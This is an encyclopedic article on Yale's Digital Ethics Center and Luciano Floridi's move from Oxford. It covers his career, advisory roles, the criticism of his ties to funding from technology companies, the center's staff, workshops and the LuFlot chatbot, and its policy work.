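# The Founding of the Yale Digital Ethics Center and Luciano Floridi's Move from Oxford

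## Floridi's work at Oxford and the announcement of his move

The Digital Ethics Center is a research unit of Yale University in New Haven, Connecticut. Yale set it up in 2023 with Luciano Floridi, an Italian and British philosopher, as its first director. Until that summer, Floridi held a chair at the Oxford Internet Institute (OII), the University of Oxford's department for the study of the internet and society. He worked there on digital ethics, the study of the moral questions raised by data, software, artificial intelligence (AI) and other digital technologies. These questions include who is responsible for a decision made by a program and how long a search engine may keep showing an old story about a private person.

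Yale was hiring one of the best-known people in digital ethics. In 2020 Floridi was the most cited living philosopher in Scopus, a large database of academic publications, and he had spent about a decade advising companies and governments on digital technology.

### From logic to information

Floridi, born in Rome in 1964, began in a conventional area of philosophy. He took his first degree at La Sapienza in Rome in 1988 and a doctorate at Warwick in 1990. He worked on philosophical logic with Susan Haack at Warwick and then with Michael Dummett at Oxford, according to his Oxford Internet Institute staff profile, *Professor Luciano Floridi*. He published a book on scepticism in 1996 and one about the internet in 1997, and he has written about computers and information ever since.

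Floridi calls his subject the philosophy of information. It covers what information is, how people and machines produce and use it, and how it bears on knowledge and on right and wrong. He treats information as part of the world, with its own properties and effects, rather than only as a description of the world. He calls the environment in which people make, use and exchange information the infosphere. This raises ethical questions, because if people live much of their lives in the infosphere, whoever designs part of it, such as a search engine or a scoring system for loan applicants, also shapes those lives, and can do so well or badly.

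Floridi planned the theory as four volumes titled *Principia Philosophiae Informationis*. *The Philosophy of Information* appeared in 2011 and *The Ethics of Information* in 2013, the year he took up his chair at the OII. *The Fourth Revolution*, a separate book about how the infosphere is changing human life, followed in 2014.

In ISSNAF's *Luciano Floridi*, a September 2026 interview with a foundation for Italian researchers in North America, Floridi argues that AI systems now complete tasks that used to need a mind, without understanding anything. He reasons that a system that does not understand what it does cannot answer for it, so responsibility stays with the people who designed, bought and deployed it, however hard it is to work out which of them should answer. He also thinks that talk of a rogue superintelligence draws attention away from duller problems such as bias, a view that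 researchers who fear losing control of AI would dispute. He gave the interview three years after moving to Yale, but he dates his argument about superintelligence to a magazine column of February 2020, when he was still at Oxford.

Floridi refers to the governance, ethical, legal and social implications of digital technologies as GELSI. His work on governance took him furthest outside academia.

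### Adviser to Google, Brussels and Whitehall

Google appointed Floridi to its advisory council on the right to be forgotten (Marshall, in *Philosophy from the Zettabyte*). Under this right, European law lets people ask a search engine to drop certain results about them. Floridi later joined a second Google body, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council.

In 2012 the European Commission, the EU's executive, made Floridi chairman of an expert group on how information technology was changing European society. He also chaired the Commission's Onlife Initiative, a project on public space in the digital transition, which became the basis for a call for research proposals in the EU's Horizon 2020 funding programme. In January 2016 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, announced a new Ethics Advisory Group with Floridi as one of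 its six members. According to *Digital Ethics, Facebook, and Bentham's Panopticon* (2016), an interview on the American Philosophical Association's blog, the group's task was to develop a new framework of digital ethics to protect people's rights, privacy and data.

Floridi also sat on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. He told ISSNAF that the group's guidelines became the ethical framework for the AI Act, the EU's law on AI, and that the time-consuming issues were bias, accountability and data governance.

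In Britain, Floridi co-chaired a Cabinet Office working group on ethics in data science. He sat on the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, and on the technology panel of the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. He also chaired the Data Ethics Group of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Luciano Floridi to chair Alan Turing Institute Data Ethics Group*, he said that digital change called for "more thinking, more collaboration, and more foresight".

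Floridi declared on his Oxford Internet Institute profile that most of this advice was unpaid. The same declaration lists Facebook, Fujitsu, Google, Microsoft and Tencent among the funders of his research over the previous five years, along with public funders such as Horizon 2020 and a British research council. Floridi therefore advised Google and Facebook and also received research funding from them. He gave no sums, so it is impossible to judge how much of the research depended on them.

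### Oxford, Hertfordshire and the Digital Ethics Lab

Floridi joined Oxford's philosophy faculty in 1990 and held various posts at the university until 2023. He held fellowships at Wolfson College until 2001, then a research fellowship in information policy, and became a fellow of St Cross College in 2006. During this period, his professorships were at other universities. He was associate professor of logic at the University of Bari in southern Italy from 2002 to 2008. In 2008 the University of Hertfordshire appointed him to a new research chair in the philosophy of information, and in 2009 he also took up a UNESCO chair there in information and computer ethics.

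He left Hertfordshire for the OII in 2013. *Floridi from Hertfordshire to Oxford*, a notice on the philosophy profession blog Leiter Reports, gave his new title as Professor of the Philosophy and Ethics of Information, with affiliations to the faculties of philosophy and computer science. His OII profile, however, lists him as a professor at Hertfordshire from 2009 to 2014 and in the Oxford chair from May 2013, so either the two posts overlapped for some months or one of the dates is imprecise.

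At the OII, Floridi, a philosopher, worked alongside lawyers and social scientists, and he was its director of research from April 2014 to December 2016. The Oxford Internet Institute (2017) launched the Digital Ethics Lab (DELab) under his leadership on 17 May 2017. The lab aimed to identify and increase the benefits of digital innovation and to avoid or reduce its risks. The announcement listed more than twenty research areas, including algorithms, cyberconflict, e-health, persuasive technologies and virtual reality. Floridi also promised "independent research, advice, solutions, and strategic options" to interested parties from all sectors, similar to the work he was already doing in London and Brussels.

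Some of the lab's staff are known, though no full list has been found. Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Italian philosopher who works on cybersecurity and the ethics of AI, was deputy director, according to Saïd Business School's *Mariarosaria Taddeo*. Sandra Wachter, a lawyer who studies the legal and ethical implications of big data, AI and robotics, is listed as a member of the lab in *Sandra Wachter*, a biographical note from STM, an association of academic publishers. The Portobello Bookshop's listing *Jessica Morley* names Josh Cowls and Jessica Morley, two doctoral researchers at the OII, as the contributors to the lab's 2020 yearbook.

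The end date of Floridi's directorship is less clear than the start date. The list of posts on his OII profile dates it from May 2017 to June 2021, two years before he left. But the profile's introductory text still describes him as running the lab, as did his Oxford college in June 2023. The list is probably the better guide, because the introductory text is clearly out of date. It also describes him as the OII's current professor, under a heading that calls him a former one.

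### The news of the move

On 9 January 2023 Daily Nous, a news site for academic philosophers, published *Floridi to Lead New Digital Ethics Center at Yale*. The notice, which mjd.id.au reposted in full, reported that Floridi had accepted an offer from Yale to become the center's founding director and a professor in the university's Cognitive Science Program. He would leave his position at Oxford, keep his commitments at the University of Bologna and start at Yale with the 2023–24 academic year. He told Daily Nous that he wanted "an interdisciplinary place" where researchers could work on GELSI across departments, and he was already inviting people to write to him about jobs.

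Exeter College, Oxford, where Floridi was a fellow by special election, announced the move on 26 June, more than five months after Daily Nous reported it. The college's announcement, *Professor Luciano Floridi to lead Digital Ethics Center at Yale University* (2023), is mostly a congratulation. It added little to the earlier report beyond a longer list of honours and the news that he would join Yale "this autumn".

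Both notices describe some of his public roles differently from his OII profile. Exeter described him as working "as an ethicist for Google" and Daily Nous as consulting for the company, but the Google roles listed on his profile are seats on advisory bodies. Both also described him as chair of a parliamentary commission on technology ethics. The closest entry on the profile is an advisory board on tech ethics within the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Data Analytics. If they meant that board, "parliamentary commission" overstates its status, because all-party groups are informal groups of members with a shared interest and have no official standing in Parliament.

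Floridi's Oxford chair ended in July 2023, and his profile at the Oxford Internet Institute (OII) lists his Yale directorship as starting the same month. This is consistent with an autumn start if the appointment formally began in July and he arrived for the new academic year. The chair is the only post he certainly gave up. His directorship of the lab had already ended according to the OII's dates, and it is unclear from Exeter's notice what would happen to his fellowship.

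Floridi kept his post at Bologna, where he was Professor of Sociology of Culture and Communication before the move. Even the shorter biographies on *PRESS*, the biography page of his website, identify him as "Luciano Floridi, Yale and Bologna". He still held both posts when ISSNAF interviewed him in 2026. Before going to Yale, he was already directing a similar center, Bologna's Centre for Digital Ethics.

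### Why he left

No interview or statement in English or Italian has come to light in which Floridi explains why he left Oxford. Daily Nous quoted him on what he meant to build and whom he meant to hire. The college notice doesn't quote him. The Yale Daily News spoke to him soon after he arrived, for *Yale establishes new Digital Ethics Center under Italian philosopher*. He made the case for the center by comparing the digital revolution to the agricultural and industrial ones, and said, "There's so much to be done." His argument supports doing the work but doesn't explain why he moved to New Haven to do it.

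At the Oxford Internet Institute, Floridi had led a research group inside a department that other people ran. Yale made him founding director of what he described to Daily Nous as "an academic unit on its own" within the Faculty of Arts and Sciences. It also gave him a professorship and the means to recruit a manager and several researchers. This independence may well have attracted him, but he has not said so publicly.

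His wife, the neuroscientist Kia Nobre, also moved in 2023, from head of Oxford's Department of Experimental Psychology to a chair at Yale, according to Academia Europaea's *Anna Christina Nobre*.

### What stayed at Oxford

It is unclear whether Oxford refilled the chair. The OII lists Floridi as its "Former Professor of Philosophy and Ethics of Information", and his page names no successor. This is weak evidence either way, because a former professor's profile is an unlikely place to name one.

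The lab's fate is no better documented. It still existed in 2021, when *Mariarosaria Taddeo*, a Women's Forum speaker page for an event that year, listed her as deputy director. No notice of its closure or of a new director has turned up. The Yale center adopted the lab's purpose, in wording too similar to be a coincidence. The Yale Daily News quoted the center's website as promising to enhance the benefits of digital innovation "while mitigating their risks and shortcomings". The OII had launched the lab six years earlier to "avoid or mitigate its risks and shortcomings".

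Research on digital ethics continued at Oxford after Floridi left. Taddeo is now Professor of Digital Ethics and Defence Technologies at the OII and, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Mariarosaria Taddeo*, leads a research group of the same name. She studies the ethics of AI and other new technologies in high-risk areas such as national defence and cybersecurity, a narrower subject than the lab's was. According to the institute's list of members, the group has included research assistants and doctoral students, one of whom works on policy responses to disinformation.

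Taddeo's professorship, which Oxford conferred in September 2023, two months after Floridi's chair ended, was a title of distinction. Oxford gives these titles to existing staff in recognition of their work, and they do not fill vacant chairs. Taddeo had been at the OII for years by then, for several of them as Floridi's deputy. The OII has not described her group as the lab's successor, so only a continuity of people and subject can be documented.

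## The center's place within Yale and its stated mission

The center is a separate unit within Yale's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, which teaches the undergraduates of Yale College and the students of the Graduate School. The encyclopedia article *Yale Faculty of Arts and Sciences* lists over 1,000 faculty members in more than 40 departments and programs across the humanities, the social sciences and the sciences. Engineering left in 2022 to become a separate unit. The center is therefore in the same division as Yale's philosophers and political scientists, but has to look outside the faculty to work with engineers.

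### A center and a professorship

Floridi directs the center, but his professorship is in the Cognitive Science Program, where psychologists, philosophers, computer scientists and others study the mind.

The center recruits its own researchers. In January 2026 Floridi invited recent PhDs to apply for postdoctoral posts at the center, where they would do independent research. He sent the invitation, *several postdocs available at Yale's Digital Ethics Center*, to a mailing list for historians of the philosophy of science. His signature listed the center's program manager and its address on Trumbull Street in New Haven. But there is no sign that the center has appointed professors. It probably depends on departments and programs for faculty posts, since Floridi's professorship is in the program.

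The center has run workshops open to anyone at Yale, but no published description of it mentions a degree or courses for credit. Such courses would more naturally belong to the Cognitive Science Program, though it is unknown how much Floridi teaches there.

Even less is known about whom Floridi reports to. Tamar Gendler, then dean of the Faculty of Arts and Sciences, described the center's purpose to the student newspaper when it opened, so he presumably reported to her. No founding document or organisation chart has been found to confirm this.

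### What "professor in the practice" means

Exeter's notice of June 2023 said that Floridi would join Yale as "Professor of Cognitive Science", which sounds like an ordinary full professorship. Fifteen months later, Yale Daily News' *New workshop series on digital ethics sparks multidisciplinary interest* (2024) gave his title as "professor of practice in cognitive science". Yale's own form, "professor in the practice", appears in Dartmouth's *Agency, Speech, and Ethics in the AI Era* (2025). Exeter probably shortened the title, but no source from 2023 gives it in full, so Yale may instead have changed his rank during his first year.

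Yale divides its arts and sciences faculty into two groups. "Ladder" faculty have tenure, a permanent appointment, or can earn it, while the rest work on contracts. The second group had 410 members, 38% of the faculty, according to the Yale Daily News article *Off the tenure track, faculty grapple with instability and inequality* (2017). Gendler told the newspaper that Yale expected ladder faculty to contribute through both research and teaching, and the others to show expertise in one or the other. In July 2017, Yale renamed the second group "instructional faculty" or "research faculty" in its Faculty Handbook, depending on their main work, the newspaper reported.

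Professors in the practice appear to belong to the contract group. A job advertisement from Yale's drama school, *Yale University Jobs*, lists the title alongside two adjunct ranks and offers a renewable term of at least three years with full faculty benefits. Floridi's term may differ, since drama is a separate school.

In Arts and Sciences, the title goes to "exceptional practitioners of their craft", according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Faculty of arts and sciences* (2025). The four recipients that autumn were a poet, a journalist, a composer and a singer. The cartoonist Alison Bechdel and the novelist Michael Cunningham already held it. Floridi is an unusual holder of the title because he made his name as a scholar. Yale may have counted his years of advising governments and companies as practice, but it has not explained the choice.

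In 2017, Yale's non-ladder faculty had worse conditions than its ladder faculty. Ladder faculty could take a sabbatical after six years, while non-ladder faculty had to apply for a single semester of paid leave, which 90% of survey respondents had never had. Non-ladder faculty also could not vote on appointments and promotions. Among respondents, 37% had three-year contracts, the most common length, and 29% had one-year contracts. Yale later made renewal easier for senior instructional faculty on multi-year contracts, who now face a full review at every second renewal instead of every renewal.

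Many of these people taught languages or introductory courses, and a philosopher of Floridi's standing may well have negotiated better terms. No source gives the length of his contract. But if he is on a renewable term, Yale can let it lapse, which it could not do with a tenured professor.

Floridi signed his January 2026 message as John K. Castle Professor in the Practice of Cognitive Science, a named chair. Dartmouth's February 2025 event page gives the title without Castle's name, so Yale probably awarded the chair between those dates, though event pages often reuse old biographies and no announcement of the chair has been found. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, an undated Moritz College of Law page for a lecture by Floridi, also gives the full title.

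John K. Castle endowed Yale's Castle Lectures, which deal with the moral foundations of society and government, according to Yale University's *Ethics, Politics and Economics*. The chair is presumably named after him, though whether he paid for it is unknown.

### What the center is for

Descriptions of the center's remit have hardly changed since 2023. That year, Peter Salovey, then Yale's president, wrote in *Artificial intelligence*, a letter to alumni, that Floridi would bring several disciplines together to study GELSI. Exeter's notice listed the same subjects and added the "human, societal, and environmental impact" of digital technologies. The remit appears again in the description of Salovey's podcast with Floridi, which Chartable (2024) lists under April of that year.

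GELSI lists what the center studies. The center's goal, which it took over from the Oxford lab, is to increase benefits and reduce risks. Hardly anyone could object to that goal, but it gives no guidance when a benefit comes with a risk, as when a hospital could improve its predictions by using more of its patients' data.

When the Yale Daily News asked Floridi what success would look like, he compared himself to a town dentist, "telling people to floss and brush before it's too late". The center should therefore catch problems while they are still easy to fix. He admitted that this can be painful, because a company may have to abandon a whole business strategy, or lawmakers may find that technology has overtaken a law. Such a center will have trouble proving its worth, because nobody can observe the harm it prevented.

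Several people described the center as a hub, but they meant different things. Exeter said in its notice that the hub would be internationally recognised. Gendler wanted "an intellectual hub for scholars and practitioners" that would let Yale find new approaches to how digital technology will shape humanity's future. Renee Sirbu, a postgraduate researcher at the center, described a place for "supporting and synthesizing" work already under way across Yale. Sirbu's version depends most on the goodwill of other departments, because a unit with a handful of researchers can't require them to take part.

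The center's mission is wider than AI. Floridi's 2026 message to job applicants also mentions robotics and social media, and his 2024 workshops covered digital sovereignty (who controls a country's data and digital infrastructure) and the links between environmental and digital issues. This breadth reflects his philosophy, in which a chatbot is one of many things that shape the infosphere.

Floridi also wants the center to have effects outside the university. He told the student paper that "we can influence legislation, business strategies, educational courses", though the center can do this only through advice, research and teaching. In May 2025 the Yale Digital Ethics Center (2025) promoted a Yale News article about its summit for state lawmakers and experts. In the post, it noted that more than 700 AI bills had appeared in 2024 and that there was no federal framework. Working with states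 makes sense for a small center, since many legislatures were writing rules at once and could use the help.

In June 2023, Exeter's notice described this policy work as if it had already begun. It described the center as "deeply engaged with informing and steering emerging policy initiatives" and as one that "sponsors public discussions", and it listed civil servants, lawmakers and people from the technology industry among the center's visitors and speakers. Floridi had not yet moved to Yale, and in January he had said he would hire a manager and the first researchers only after the summer. No record of a public event at the center before that autumn has turned up. The passage is best read as a plan, perhaps copied from text for the center's future website.

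### What Yale already had

People at Yale had been working on the ethics of AI for almost two decades. Wendell Wallach, a former computer consultant, taught undergraduate seminars on robot ethics there in 2004 and 2005. In 2005 he became chair of a technology and ethics study group at the university's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics, according to the encyclopedia article *Wendell Wallach*. He still held the post when Shelton (2016) interviewed him about the principles that should guide machines in security and public safety.

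Wallach is best known for *Moral Machines* (2009), which he wrote with the philosopher Colin Allen. In the podcast interview *An ethos for the future with Wendell Wallach* (Byford and Wallach, 2024), he recalled that perhaps a hundred people in the world cared about these questions when he began. His field, machine ethics, includes work on making AI systems sensitive to ethical considerations. Floridi puts more weight on the people who build and use those systems. But the two agree on a central point, that it is deeply wrong for people to hand their responsibility to machines.

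Wendell Wallach stepped down as chair of the study group in 2019, according to his speaker's biography from SNF Nostos. It is unclear whether the group continued, and no source describes the new center as its successor. Wallach's group was part of a bioethics center, whereas Floridi's center focuses entirely on digital technology.

Yale's other main venture in the area was the Schmidt Program on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technologies, and National Power. The former Google chairman Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy set it up in December 2021 at what was then the Jackson Institute for Global Affairs. Schmidt Futures, the couple's philanthropic organisation, said the program was meant to encourage the interdisciplinary study of AI. Wallach (2022) put the gift that funded it at $15.3 million in *The techno-military-industrial-academic complex*, a Fortune article attacking the gift.

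Wallach argued that technology money was setting universities' agendas and that Schmidt was encouraging a new cold war with China. He pointed out that the program's name refers to "National Power" rather than "International Cooperation". Ted Wittenstein, who ran international security studies at Yale, assured him that the program needed critical perspectives. Wallach replied that institutions commonly co-opt and marginalize critical voices.

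This argument is relevant to Floridi's center, which has run workshops with the Schmidt Program since its first semester. An ethics center could be the critical voice that Wittenstein promised, or it could lend respectability to a program whose direction others have set. The joint workshops alone are not enough to tell which. Wittenstein said that Floridi's work offered a useful framework for thinking about military and surveillance uses of AI and about competition between the United States and China, all of which are the program's own subjects.

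Yale was also expanding computer science when it founded the center. Salovey reported in his letter that enrolment in computer science courses had grown 40%, from 2,286 in 2017–18 to 3,205 in 2021–22, and that the department had added seven tenure-track faculty members in the previous year. Some of Yale's computer scientists were already studying ethical questions. Nisheeth Vishnoi, for example, worked on removing bias from chatbots and on stopping new tools from invading privacy or exploiting underprivileged groups.

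Salovey presented the center as part of this wider effort, and wrote that universities must balance research on AI with a duty to inform its ethical development. In 2023 Yale already had people working on digital ethics, but no unit with that as its main job. The bioethics group, the Schmidt Program and the computer scientists each covered only part of Floridi's subject.

### Who proposed it and who paid

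No source identifies who first proposed the center or who pays for it. Daily Nous reported an offer from Yale, but either side could have raised the idea. Salovey's letter, Gendler's statement and the student paper's report on the new center mention no donor, and no budget has turned up.

The known gifts don't explain how the center is funded. The Schmidt Program co-sponsored workshops, but that is not evidence that Schmidt money founded or sustains the center. Floridi's chair is named for Castle, but a gift for a chair normally supports a professor rather than a research unit.

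Yale has since put much more of its own money into AI. Its next president, Maurie McInnis, said in *AI at Yale*, an alumni magazine interview, that the university had committed more than $150 million to help faculty, staff and students explore AI, partly by buying the processors that run it. McInnis traced Yale's current plans to a task force that first met in 2024, after the center had opened, and did not mention the center. Yale may have paid for the center out of general funds, but that is a guess.

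The center's funding matters because Floridi's research at Oxford had received money from Google, Facebook and Microsoft. McInnis argued in the same interview that a university can judge AI objectively because its jobs "don't depend on the financial success of a particular platform". Without a list of the center's funders, outsiders can't check whether that is true of the center, whose job is to judge AI.

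## First staff, early work and reception

### Hiring the first researchers

When Floridi accepted Yale's offer, the center he was to direct had no staff. He told Daily Nous in January 2023 that he would hire a manager and several pre- and postdoctoral researchers "as soon as I find my bearings at Yale, after the summer". In the notice, which mjd.id.au reposted, he did not yet describe any particular job but invited anyone interested to email him a short CV and a research proposal, each preferably one page long.

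Floridi began recruiting earlier than planned. On 11 April 2023 he advertised full-time postdoctoral and postgraduate positions on a mailing list for philosophers of science (*Jobs at Yale*, 2023). He also sent the advertisement to a computer science list, which fits his request for candidates "from a variety of backgrounds". The early start probably explains why he had a team so soon after he arrived.

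In autumn 2023, the Yale Daily News reported that the new center had five researchers, three international fellows and two undergraduate research assistants besides Floridi. The exact date of the article is uncertain. The reporter wrote that Floridi had founded the center "this year" and that it was holding weekly workshops "this semester". At least two workshops had already taken place, so the article is very unlikely to be from before mid-September.

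The first manager on record is Joanna Carmona, whom Floridi listed as program manager in his email signature in January 2026.

The newspaper named only one member of the first team, the postgraduate researcher Renée Sirbu. Nicolas Gertler, a first-year student, was a research assistant at the center by April 2024 and may have been one of the two undergraduates.

Some of the center's later researchers had studied at Floridi's other universities. Jessica Morley, who had contributed to the Oxford lab's 2020 yearbook as a doctoral researcher, was on the Yale team by May 2025, when the center congratulated "our very own" Morley on a prize-listed paper. Emmie Hine wrote a master's thesis at the Oxford Internet Institute comparing American and Chinese policies on AI. Two biographies, Stereopsia's *Emmie HINE* and the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Emmie Hine*, describe her as a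 research associate at Yale and a doctoral candidate at Bologna and KU Leuven in Belgium. No source gives a start date for Morley or Hine, so either may have joined after the first autumn.

### Brain chips and national infrastructure

The Yale Daily News described two of the center's first research projects. One was about the ethical and legal framework for chips used in neural interfaces, which connect a brain to a computer. Such a chip might let a paralysed person move a cursor, but it also picks up brain signals, which raises the question of who may store or sell them.

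The other project was about national control of digital infrastructure. A government that depends on a foreign company's servers and software has to consider how far it can enforce its own laws on them and whether it could keep working if the company withdrew.

The infrastructure project is better documented. In May 2025 the Yale Digital Ethics Center announced a paper on digital sovereignty by Hine, David Wong and Floridi. They traced the history of American antitrust cases against large technology companies, found that enforcers' attitudes had shifted, and compared approaches around the world.

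The center's posts from December 2024 to July 2025 include no paper on neural chips. The closest is a paper by Sirbu and Floridi on biocomputing, which is computing with biological materials and processes such as DNA and protein synthesis. The paper may have grown out of the earlier project, but biocomputing is a different subject from connecting a computer to a brain.

### The workshops

In its first semester the center ran a weekly workshop series with the Schmidt Program and International Security Studies, a research hub at the Jackson School of Global Affairs. According to the Yale Daily News, the sessions included "Methodology: How to Develop Ethical Evaluations", "The Age of Design: Cut and Paste" and "Artificial Intelligence and its Ethical Challenges". The AI session covered the opportunities and limits of using AI in society.

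The partners specialized in security, but these three sessions were general introductions. "Cut and Paste" probably refers to Floridi's idea that digital technology separates things that used to go together, such as attending a meeting and being in the room, and joins others that used to be apart.

Ted Wittenstein, the executive director of International Security Studies, said participants came from the Jackson School, the law school, the computer science department and Yale College. This is some evidence that the center was drawing people from across the university, as Floridi had hoped, though Wittenstein gave no attendance figures.

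A second series began in September 2024, with the Schmidt Program again as co-sponsor. It closely resembled the first, though the Yale Daily News called it new. The series consisted of ten weekly 75-minute workshops, held on Mondays at 5 p.m. Students, postdocs and faculty from any part of Yale could attend, whatever their level of expertise. Registration opened on the Tuesday before each session, and places were first come, first served.

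Floridi spent much of the opening session on method, introducing intuition, lenses and levels of abstraction. In his philosophy, a level of abstraction is the set of features someone chooses to consider when describing a thing. An engineer might consider the error rate of a hospital's AI system, while a patient might want to know who made the decision, and they could argue without noticing that they are describing the system at different levels. Floridi told the audience that digital ethics needs this kind of precision because its topics have no easy definitions.

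The series was meant to give attendees a basic understanding of the field, but Floridi also wanted to convince them that they were living through a revolution and recruit them to help direct it. He advised them to "bypass the moment of self doubt." This is odd advice from a philosopher, and a sceptic might have wanted a session on whether the comparison with the Industrial Revolution is sound.

### A chatbot of the director

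The center's best-known early product was LuFlot, a chatbot trained on more than thirty years of Floridi's writing. It was a student's idea for making that work easier to use, and Gertler and Rithvik Sabnekar, a high school student, released it in April 2024. Users could ask about the ethics, philosophy and uses of AI, for example whether AI harms the environment or which regulations apply to it.

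In the Blog of the APA's *Luflot the first philosopher powered chatbot* (2024), the interviewer noted that LuFlot combined material from several works and cited them in its answers. The citations let users check the answers, which was necessary because some contained fabricated information. Under Floridi's view of responsibility, people rather than the bot must answer for those mistakes.

The bot received 11,000 queries from more than 85 countries in its first two weeks, according to Coffey (2024) in *Yale freshman creates AI chatbot with answers on AI ethics*. Gertler was surprised by how far it had spread. The number of queries is evidence of curiosity, but it doesn't measure how many people came back or whether the answers were accurate.

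### A friendly reception

The philosophy press treated the center mainly as news about Floridi. Daily Nous announced his appointment without comment. *Say Hello to this Philosopher's ExTRA*, apparently also a Daily Nous post, discussed the chatbot, LuFlot. It predicted many more such bots and proposed the name "Extended Thought and Response Agent" for them. It pointed out that LuFlot could also suggest what Floridi might think about topics he had never covered. Neither post assessed the center's research, which had barely begun.

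The Yale Daily News, Yale's student newspaper, covered the center warmly in 2023 and 2024. Its first article quoted Floridi, his dean, one of his researchers, a workshop partner and a student who had attended. The first four had a stake in the center's success. Wittenstein praised Floridi's work as a framework for thinking about military AI, but he was speaking about a series his own institute helped run.

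The students and visitors had less reason to flatter anyone, although they had chosen to attend. Victoria Lacombe, a senior in 2023, thought the law did not yet adequately address AI and came because Floridi was "on the forefront of addressing this gap". A year later, the Yale Daily News interviewed three people after the opening workshop. Tina Zeng, a first-year student, had come partly because a breach at an education technology company had exposed her school data. Alma Fitzgerald, a junior in global affairs, had heard about the series from her professor and wanted to know what AI meant for her subject. Chenghao Sun, a visiting scholar at the law school's China center, said the workshop had reinforced the importance of working across disciplines. These few favorable comments, made after an introductory class, are little evidence of the quality of the center's scholarship.

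In April 2024, Yale's president, Peter Salovey, featured Floridi in an episode of his podcast, *Yale Talk*, titled "Navigating the AI Revolution Responsibly". Salovey used the podcast to share campus news and talk to people at Yale. The episode shows that he was happy to promote the center, but he was hardly an independent judge of it, since Yale had founded it during his presidency. No transcript of the episode has been found.

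### The older criticism of Floridi's funding

No published criticism of Yale's decision to appoint Floridi has turned up. But journalists had questioned his ties to technology companies for several years before the move, and those questions are relevant to the center because he directs it.

Williams (2019) reported in *How Big Tech funds the debate on AI ethics* that Google had given Oxford at least £17 million over five years. Much of it paid for technical research, but Google also supported work on AI ethics at the OII, which refused to disclose the size of its individual Google grants.

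In January 2017 Floridi, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt published an article arguing that European data law gave people no right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. The three then received a Google grant for work on auditing such decisions. The OII said the grant had paid for an internal workshop at the company. The grant came after the article, so it can't have paid for it, and the article was about what the law contained, not whether people should be given explanations. But the order of events fits a subtler worry, that companies look for scholars whose conclusions already suit them.

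An anonymous academic quoted in *How Google quietly funds Europe’s leading tech policy institutes* (Clarke, Williams and Swindels, 2021) said companies were trying to amplify "the criticism they can structurally live with". The article described Floridi as one of Europe's best-connected and most highly funded experts on technology policy, and named DeepMind, Google's AI company, as another of his funders. Researchers at the institutions it covered said they had felt no outward pressure to go easy on their funders.

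The sharpest objection was to Floridi's work for the European Commission. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) named him as one of several academics on the Commission's expert group on AI who had funding ties to large technology companies. Business representatives already held 26 of the group's 56 seats. While he was a member, Floridi published a paper on AI principles for which he declared direct funding from Google and Facebook. In late 2020 he said he was talking to "some major companies" that hoped to make a lot of money from auditing AI once it was regulated.

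Floridi told EUobserver that he did all his research and advisory work "with full academic freedom and without influence from funders". Victoria Nash, the OII's director, gave Clarke and colleagues a similar answer and pointed out that many of the institute's faculty and students were among the strongest critics of technology firms. An OII spokesperson added that most of its research money came from research councils, charities and foundations.

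These replies address the charge that funders dictate results, and none of the three articles shows a funder dictating Floridi's. The replies do not address the argument of Mohamed Abdalla, a researcher at the University of Toronto, who told EUobserver that money need not change anyone's mind. Academics who dislike large technology companies are less likely to apply for their money, so friendlier academics get more of it and their views become overrepresented. This can happen even if every scholar is honest. Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor whom Williams quoted, went further and argued that universities should not take any money from a company to study the ethics of its core business.

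Neither student newspaper article about the center raised any of this. Daily Nous mentioned Floridi's consulting for Google as one of his accomplishments. That coverage presented Floridi as a leading expert on the ethics of digital technology but didn't mention who had paid for some of his research.

### From 2025 onwards

As part of its plan to influence legislation, the center held a summit for state lawmakers in spring 2025. Yale News, the university's own outlet, covered it on 7 May and presented the center as helping lawmakers balance innovation and regulation. In its post sharing the article, the center named no state that took part and no bill that changed as a result. Claudio Novelli, another researcher at the center, had just written a paper with Akriti Gaur and Floridi on where American AI regulation might go after the Trump administration revoked its predecessor's executive order.

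By then the center was publishing on a wide range of subjects. Morley's paper reviewed 28 AI models that predict which patients will need healthcare and found little evidence that they improve care. Floridi had promised early warnings of this kind, but health services were already using such tools widely. In July 2025 several members proposed a licence that would extend "copyleft" to AI. Copyleft requires anyone who builds on a piece of open-source code to share the result on the same terms, and the new licence would apply that principle to models trained on the code.

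The center remained closely tied to Floridi's own research. He was an author of at least thirteen of the fifteen papers it promoted between January and July 2025. One of the other two was center fellow Tyler Schroder's undergraduate thesis, which Yale's computer science department named an outstanding project.

In February 2025 the center advertised postdoctoral posts for that autumn, including one in social data science, which is more quantitative than most of the center's work. In January 2026 Floridi advertised for several more postdocs, with a deadline of 1 March.
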